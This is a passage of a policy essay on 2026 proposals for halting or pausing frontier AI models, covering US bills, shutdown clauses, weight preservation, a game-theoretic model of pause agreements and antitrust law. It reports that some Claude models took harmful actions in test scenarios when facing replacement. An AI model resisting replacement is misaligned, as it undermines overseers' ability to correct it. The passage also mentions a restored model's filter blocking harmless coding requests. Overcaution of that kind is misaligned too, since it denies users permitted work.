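In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would carry out mandatory tests on models above a compute threshold, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three dangers. Only unacceptable risks in those areas would justify a halt, and the system would need safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei thought AI was becoming too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He did not specify who would hear an appeal or lift an order.

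Days later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bill Anthropic circulated in the autumn limits the government's power much more precisely. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and no other federal body could suspend its development, release or internal use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents leading labs recently reported caused harm on that scale. But a judge could halt a model before any harm occurred, because the test is foreseeable risk.

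Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of not halting the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July.

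Anthropic's caution is understandable after June, when an order took effect immediately, before any judge had reviewed it. But a judge who must start from scratch may be slow to rule, and a swarm of escaped agents would keep operating in the meantime.

By 30 November Amodei had moved towards supporting a stronger government power. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises his new principles, under which the government could block training and internal use as well as release, subject to a defined administrative process. If the government could block only releases, a developer could keep building during a pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that developers would have to meet mandatory safety thresholds before advancing further. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would be easier for a developer to accept because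 it would end on a fixed date without anyone's permission.

Hot Air also suggests that Anthropic's friends and funders would control the evaluators. The article too readily equates shared connections with control, but whoever chooses and pays the evaluators will influence when a halt begins and ends. Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

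### The three proposals in Congress

By early December, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

The FRONTIER Act sets out the most detailed power to order a pause. The July version, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending one. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from the same office, the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order,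 and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. A provisional order would last about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals possible, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

Defying an order could cost a developer $10 million a day for each violation. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so one such fine would hardly deter it, but the threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations probably would.

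Trahan revised the bill in November so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. The new text had not appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the emergency terms could still change.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it, so the government would not have to order a halt.

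The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described a separate emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues expect the emergency power to take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures only after 18 months.

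| Proposal | Who can trigger a halt | On what evidence | Who hears a challenge | How the halt ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | The government | Outside tests show unacceptable risk in one of four areas | Not specified | Not specified |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | The judge decides before any halt | Unclear |
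| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | An administrative hearing, then federal courts | The order lapses unless the secretary renews it, or a court overturns it |
| MONITOR Act | No order needed; release requires approval | Tests by independent organisations | Unclear | The regulator approves the model |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | The commerce secretary | Failure to meet federal standards, or serious and immediate danger | Sponsors promise due process; details still in draft | Unclear |

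The proposals differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act the order lapses and the developer resumes, so even a six-month pause would need at least one renewal. Under the MONITOR Act the model stays unreleased. Automatic expiry therefore lowers *q*, the chance in the earlier example that a pause drags on, while licensing raises it. A developer that worries about a slow or hostile regulator should prefer the FRONTIER Act, but one that worries about rivals restarting too soon might prefer licensing. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. That would go furthest, since only a new act of Congress could lift it.

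A joint pause also needs a power that covers careful developers as well as careless ones. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are poorly suited to this, because the secretary would have to show an imminent catastrophe for each model. The MONITOR Act's licences would apply to everyone, but they concern release, so training could continue. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to specify and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities, or the inputs used to develop those models, can grow. The wording suggests that companies might propose the limits themselves, which would leave them some control.

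A commerce secretary who answers to President Trump would hold all these powers, and Trump has rejected a slowdown. AP reports that Democrats will retake Congress in January, but they have not agreed on which ideas to pass. If a future president ordered a pause, developers would have to consider that that president or the next one could end it early to catch up with China.

### The dispute over California's shutdown clause

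Developers first fought over such powers in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from training a model that cost more than $100 million unless they could promptly carry out a "full shutdown". In an early version, this covered every copy, including those on other people's computers. Open-source developers objected that nobody could recall weights the public had already downloaded. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the clause to training and to models under the developer's control. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still warned that programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could switch off.

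The shutdown clause was less intrusive than it sounds. It would have required each developer to be able to shut off its own model, but the developer would have written down the conditions for doing so and decided when to act on them.

The harder question was who could force a developer to act before anything had gone wrong. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove from the bill the state's power to enforce it before a catastrophe. Legislators then limited most penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, with OpenAI arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. *California could be the first state to require standards* (Myrow, August 2024) reported that Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed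 the bill in September. Later state bills concentrated on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

Amodei said in June 2026 that he had had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because rules written so early might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this in its own policies, where requirements that mattered little could take up most of the effort. This is a good argument for giving a regulator discretion to address dangers the rules miss, but developers fear that discretion when they don't trust the regulator.

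The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is a federal successor to the shutdown clause. It would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the bill covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. According to the bill text in *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Lieu's office, a developer under a shutdown order would have to preserve the model's weights, which makes the shutdown reversible and so a little easier to accept.

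The companies' positions since 2024 suggest that they object less to a halt itself than to particular people controlling it. OpenAI asked for federal rules in 2024, but when the federal government limited the launch of GPT-5.6, Altman disliked officials choosing the customers. In 2024, Anthropic opposed enforcement before a disaster had happened. It wanted a judge involved in October 2026 and accepted an administrative process in November. Musk backed a state law that his rivals opposed. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Musk reportedly objected that such a body would entrench the leading labs. If he meant this, he may be more willing to let a government stop his company than to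 let his competitors do it.

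## Whether a paused developer could recover its position

Letting someone else decide when a pause ends is riskier for a developer that couldn't recover its position afterward. A developer can store a trained model's files indefinitely, but customers and staff may leave during the pause, and any lead it has shrinks for as long as rivals keep working.

### Restoring a model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it put to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives the reason as avoiding "irreversibly closing any doors". Storing a model costs little, but the cost of keeping models available to customers rises roughly in line with their number. The promise keeps it possible to bring a model back but does not guarantee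 that anyone can use it. Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company has not committed to doing the same for other models.

Anthropic also had a safety reason. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. The company hopes to make this less likely by changing how it trains and retires models. If that works, preserving the weights could make a shutdown easier to carry out as well as to reverse. But stored weights can be stolen, so preserving a dangerous model leaves some of the risk in place.

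OpenAI showed how quickly a developer can reverse a shutdown. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, its previous flagship, from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said the old model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within three days Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and it had returned by the following Wednesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him admitting that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities.

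OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it could restore the model without showing that anything had become safer. Users might have pressed just as hard for the model's return if OpenAI had withdrawn it because it was dangerous. A developer that can reverse a shutdown in days may find it hard to maintain one.

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's second retirement in January, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Some of them protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but OpenAI retired it on 13 February for everyone except software developers and some business customers. Most users had moved to newer models within six months, even though GPT-4o was still available. A developer that withdrew a model for that long while better ones appeared could find that few people wanted it back, even if it restored the model perfectly.

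### Winning back customers

The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best evidence on whether customers come back. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the government's order. Chandrakant Agrawal, who runs the software company AppSquadz, warned that a sudden withdrawal can disrupt whole business processes and that companies should not depend on a single AI provider.

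Anthropic's customers mostly stayed. Hammond (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that the company's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, but then recovered. Its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* found that 43.5% of the American businesses in its spending data paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June.

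Fable 5 itself did less well, accounting for only about 11% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. Ramp blamed the model's high price, and Hammond said the government's data retention rules had also put customers off. Anthropic had also added a stricter safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often, which made the restored model slightly less convenient.

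This is encouraging for a developer considering a short shutdown, but Fable 5 was gone for less than three weeks and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. A longer withdrawal would give customers time to rebuild their systems around a competitor's model. Companies that follow Agrawal's advice will find the next withdrawal less disruptive, but they will also be able to switch developers more easily.

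The effect on staff is harder to assess because the halts so far were too short to show how many researchers would leave during a long pause, or whether a developer could rehire them afterwards.

### Why reversibility lowers the bar

Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) explained why people should be more reluctant to take a step they can't undo. Someone who builds on wild land can't turn it back into wilderness. If they expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, they have another reason to wait, because once they build they can't act on what they learn. Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value".

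The same reasoning applies to a model that may be dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model earns its developer $10 billion in each of two periods if it is safe, but causes a net loss of $30 billion a period if it is dangerous. The developer assigns a probability *p* to its being dangerous. Research will show whether the model is dangerous by the end of the first period, even if the model is not running.

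If the developer keeps the model running, it expects to earn 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* in the first period. In the second, it runs the model only if research has shown it to be safe, so it expects 10(1 − *p*). The total is

20 − 50*p*.

If the developer deletes the model, it earns nothing in either period, so deletion is better than running the model only if *p* is above 40%. If it switches the model off but stores the weights, it earns nothing in the first period and expects $10(1 − *p*) billion in the second. This is better than running the model if *p* is above 25%. If *p* is 30%, for example, running the model is worth $5 billion, deleting it is worth nothing, and switching it off while storing the weights is worth $7 billion.

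The difference arises entirely because the developer might later learn whether the model is safe. If it could never find out, either kind of shutdown would be worthwhile above 25%. The possibility of learning raises the threshold for deletion because the developer might discover that it has deleted a safe and profitable model. But if it could learn only by running the model for customers, a temporary shutdown would also need a probability above 40%. A developer that does no safety research during a shutdown therefore gives up the main advantage of being able to reverse it.

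Losing customers makes a shutdown partly irreversible. If only half of the revenue returned with the model, the developer should switch it off temporarily when *p* is above 33%. A developer deciding whether to pause training faces a similar calculation, but it risks losing its lead rather than its customers. The less of that lead it expects to recover, the more danger it will want to see before it pauses.

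Continuing can also be irreversible. A developer can't undo a catastrophe or recall published weights, which strengthens the case for stopping early. Heavy investment weakens that case. The OECD notes that spending on specialised equipment, such as fishing fleets, can be irreversible. Data centres are more adaptable than fishing boats, but Anthropic's compute commitments will still be hard to escape. If the company expected to learn soon whether it should pause, it had a reason to commit to less.

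### How fast a lead disappears

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, models two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. Let *a* be the speed of its own research, *G* the gap in capability, and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. Its speed is then

*a* + δ*G*.

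If the leader stops, the follower learns less and less from it as the gap closes. Starting from a gap of *G*₀, and with *a* constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) months.

Gan assumes that this takes 12 months, following a judgement by the AI Futures Project. In this simple version of the model, a follower six months behind would get about 80% of its initial progress from the leader. It would close about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In the full version, where research accelerates, the initial share is 81%.

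That share follows from the assumed lead and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. With the same 12-month catch-up time, the simple version gives 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. If the follower learned nothing from the leader and kept pace through its own research, a six-month lead would last only six months.

A leader that slows down can do much better than one that stops. To stay ahead, it only has to match the follower's own research, which in Gan's main scenario takes about 0.86% of the leader's compute. If the leader uses only 0.5% of its compute for capability research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

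A leader that pauses while its rival cheats might still recover its position. In one of Gan's examples, two countries agree to a 36-month pause, but the follower cheats from the start while the leader pauses for the full term. The follower passes the leader's frozen capability after 12 months, but the leader is still first to develop AI that surpasses the top human experts, in month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from once it is ahead, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. A leader could not count on recovering against a stronger rival.

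### The response window

In a joint pause that both countries observe, the gap between them stays the same. But both keep adding compute, so a country that secretly restarts late in the pause advances faster than one that restarts early. The response window, the time a country has to react after its rival starts cheating, shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after a year and 5.74 months after two years. If inspectors need ten months to discover a secret project, they will find it in time if it starts when the pause does, but too late if it starts a year into the pause.

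To find out how long the agreement can last, Gan assigns each country a value of 1 for surviving and a further 4 for full strategic control. The countries share that control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are then:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
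|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time (a successful breakout) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. If monitoring lets a country discover cheating in time, it will restart its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheating country then also gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is *q*, cheating is worth *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which is less than the 2.5 from cooperating once *q* exceeds about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time.

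As the window shrinks, the inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32%. Let *m* be the rate per month at which they would discover an active secret project. The chance that they discover it within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so *mw* has to be at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 0.0556. The window therefore has to be at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months. It falls below that at month 18.9, after which the monitoring needed would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperating adds.

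| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Payoff from cooperating, after that cost | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough for the countries, and cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, the 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't start.

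The countries can also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. Gan estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about 32%. In the payoffs, that reduction lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.44 months is enough and cooperation holds through month 25.5.

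Cooperation also depends on each country being able to restart quickly. If a country needs one month to resume after discovering that its rival has cheated, cooperation lasts only until month 14.8. If it needs two months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. A developer that had lost its researchers during a pause, or committed its spare compute to customers, could easily need longer. It would then have trouble recovering its position, and its rivals would have less reason to fear that it would restart.

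### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan had no evidence for the chosen values of survival and control, the risks, the cost of monitoring or the equal shares of control. The 12-month window for responding to cheating by the leader is also an assumption. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and a year's progress at full speed is enough for the leader to win, cooperation ends at month 12.4. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, it ends at month 10.9.

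The agreement can fail if racing is too dangerous or not dangerous enough. The 40% risk of catastrophe in a race is half the 80% that Gan's own simulation produces. With the simulated risks, racing is so dangerous at first that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by restarting. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. If Gan instead sets the danger of full-speed development at 25%, racing together is not bad enough to justify much monitoring, and the agreement fails almost immediately.

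The shrinking window is a much more reliable result than any of these dates, because it follows from compute growing while capabilities stand still, however much each country values winning. The window would stop shrinking if the agreement also froze each side's compute, but developers have already ordered enormous amounts of compute for the coming years.

### From countries to companies

Leading AI companies are more alike than Gan's two countries, which leaves less time to respond. In Gan's main scenario, the follower's own research progresses as if it had 1.7% of the leader's compute. A rival also six months behind, but with the same compute as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months through its own research alone. Preventing it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With such a rival, an agreement could start at half of Gan's original monitoring cost, but not at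 the full cost.

By the same formula, a rival three months behind with equal compute, which is closer to the situation of the leading American labs, would catch up in about 2.6 months. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up more than half of that time. If two developers are level, either could take the lead as soon as it cheated, so whether the agreement holds depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. In Gan's model, cooperation between equals fails from the start if a lead of six months of progress is decisive, but lasts until month 12.4 if it takes 12 months of progress.

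The payoffs apply less well to companies, which compete for customers and profits more than for strategic control. A company that resumes training still has to win back any customers it lost. Each company would also have to watch several rivals. On the other hand, a government can punish a company that cheats, even after the company has taken the lead, whereas no comparable authority can punish the United States or China.

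Companies might also agree to a much shorter pause than Gan's 36 months. If the pause were fixed at six months, a rival with equal compute that was six months behind would have to start cheating within about two months to catch up before the leader resumed. A rival three months behind could wait almost four months.

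## Antitrust law and other legal risks of agreeing to pause

Even a six-month pause would create a legal problem if companies agreed to it, because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. A developer that pauses on its own doesn't break this rule, but the leading developers have mostly offered to slow down only if their rivals do too.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

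Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". To win a Section 1 case, the government or a private plaintiff must prove that two or more companies made an agreement. Parallel conduct alone isn't enough. If Google delays a model because it sees OpenAI delaying one, neither has violated Section 1, even if both benefit. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, or the judge should dismiss the suit.

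Courts examine most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as illegal per se, because it is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

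Felstead cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn output limits among competitors outright. The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason to the limits that the NCAA, the college sports association, had set on televised football, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. The NCAA still lost. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build models without the others.

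An agreement can also break the law by slowing research. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. The carmakers had allegedly held back a technology that would have made their products less harmful. AI developers would be more sympathetic defendants because they would be holding back a technology they consider dangerous, but if a court treated their agreement as illegal per se, it would not consider their reasons.

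Safety arguments have carried little weight even under the rule of reason. In the leading case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price, and the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It refused to consider whether the argument was true, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

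Developers would do better to argue that their agreement improves the product. They would be tempted to argue instead that competition pushes everyone to move too fast, since that is why they want a joint slowdown, but this is almost the same argument as the one above. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Court accepted that private safety standards can benefit consumers if they rest on objective expert judgement and the process keeps interested companies from biasing it. A common test that every model must pass before release fits that description better than a six-month halt for all models, safe or not. Felstead thinks a court might also treat AI more leniently because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people outside any transaction, but a developer's lawyers would have to weigh the years of litigation needed to find out.

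The risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead sees little danger if each lab decides for itself under public pressure, and much more if the labs sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts between each lab and the same auditor, which tests models and triggers pauses, are easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to work, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

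### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the coordination began with the employees' statement in July, and that the companies' agreement to slow down was made mainly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. They claim this harmed them because slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

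The plaintiffs are suing over who controls a slowdown more than over whether AI is dangerous. They accept that each company may slow down for safety on its own. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to the companies asking for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of a private agreement, which they say replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if powerful for-profit companies control safety through such agreements.

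The case is at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate it, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). By early December, no ruling had been reported on whether the plaintiffs had alleged enough for the case to continue.

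### Whether an endorsement can be an agreement

Companies can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court held that knowing of the plan and taking part in it was enough to make them parties to an illegal agreement.

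The plaintiffs could argue that Amodei's essay was a letter of this kind. Amodei asked for agreed limits on progress, and three rivals responded favourably within hours. But they accepted very little. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Musk's reply nor Altman's fully endorsed the plan. Altman promised to admit evaluators, but this doesn't reduce output, and nobody specified a speed or a date.

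The companies haven't clearly acted on a common plan either. Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models through the autumn. OpenAI's 11-day halt in September and Anthropic's current delay look more like the result of an agreement, but each company gave its own security reasons, and they made their announcements about two months apart.

The AI subscribers can cite plenty of public statements but hardly any coordinated cuts, and a recent ruling from the same court suggests that this weakens their case. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise let consumers proceed with a suit accusing Samsung, SK hynix and Micron of conspiring to restrict the supply of DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. The consumers alleged that the three companies had cut production at the same time and abandoned older kinds of chip together. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026)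 quotes Wise comparing this to "hawks flying in formation". Even actual cuts aren't always enough, since in 2022 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims against the same companies over an earlier supply restriction.

Public statements can still keep a case in court for years. In 2015 passengers accused the four largest American airlines of limiting the number of seats, partly by publicly praising "capacity discipline". The judge let the case proceed, two airlines settled for a total of $60 million, and in 2023 the judge refused to end the case against the other two without a trial. On the public evidence, the September endorsements probably don't amount to an agreement. But if the same companies later held back their models at the same time, a court could treat those endorsements as evidence of one.

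Conditional offers to pause carry a further risk because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that merely invites a competitor to collude, even if the competitor never answers. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, whose chief executive had used an earnings call to set out the terms on which the company would end a price war. Anthropic's statement that it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did has a similar form, though a very different purpose. The risk is small, since the FTC would normally just order a company to stop making such offers. But it gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording, which makes an offer less useful to the rivals meant to rely on it.

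### What a lost case would cost

Customers who win an antitrust suit receive three times their losses. Under the earlier estimate, Anthropic would take in about $39 billion during a six-month joint pause. If a court found that its customers had overpaid by 5% (an invented figure), they would have lost about $2 billion, and Anthropic would owe them about $5.9 billion. That is much less than the $16 billion that the pause itself would cost.

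However, each member of an illegal agreement is liable for the losses of every member's customers, and it can't sue the other members for a share of what it pays. If the other members' combined sales equalled Anthropic's, Anthropic could owe $11.8 billion. In the earlier example, the reduction in danger was worth $25 billion to the company, so a joint pause left it $9 billion ahead. Paying only its own customers would reduce that gain to about $3 billion, and paying every member's customers would turn it into a loss.

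A judge could also order the companies to abandon the pause after they had paid for much of it. Criminal prosecution is less likely, because the Justice Department usually reserves it for plain cartels. But an executive convicted under section 1 can go to prison for up to ten years, and even a small chance of prison could matter more to the person deciding whether to pause than damages the company would pay.

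### Waivers, letters and lobbying

Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The agencies can promise not to sue, but they can't waive private plaintiffs' rights, so such a promise would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. The request is also narrower than Amodei's plan, because it covers only conversations, while the plan requires limits on progress.

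Informal support from officials doesn't protect companies from antitrust liability either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to raise prices, but the Supreme Court said that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The White House accord provides for regular meetings between its signatories, but President Trump's signature on it wouldn't protect them if they agreed at one of those meetings on a speed limit for AI development.

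A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A favourable letter would remove most of the fear of prosecution, but customers and state governments could still sue. The department could also change its position later, and political changes make that a real concern. In 2019 it investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the first Trump administration wanted, and dropped the matter the following year.

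Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, developers may also lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition. The doctrine probably protects the July statement, which asked for government support, but it doesn't protect a private pause while Congress considers the request. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington jointly refused to take new cases until the city raised their fees, and the Supreme Court held that their political aim was no defence.

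Altman's view is that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption. He is right about steps OpenAI can take by itself, such as admitting outside evaluators and meeting its own safety standards, but an agreement with Anthropic on how fast to train could still be unlawful.

### Protection that would cover an actual pause

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government mobilise industry, is the strongest existing protection. The president or a delegated official can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies after finding a direct threat to national defence. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work, and officials monitor the companies' meetings. A company that follows the approved terms has a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In an emergency, it can also have a defence against claims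 for breach of contract.

The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using a law about production for an agreement to make less of something would be unusual, and a plaintiff might challenge it. The larger obstacle is political, because the agreement would need the support of an administration whose president has rejected a slowdown.

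Congress could exempt a joint pause from antitrust law. It gave joint research ventures more limited protection in a 1984 law, which guarantees that courts will judge them under the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses if the members notify the government. Developers could use this law for a shared safety laboratory, but it doesn't protect most agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it wouldn't cover a pause.

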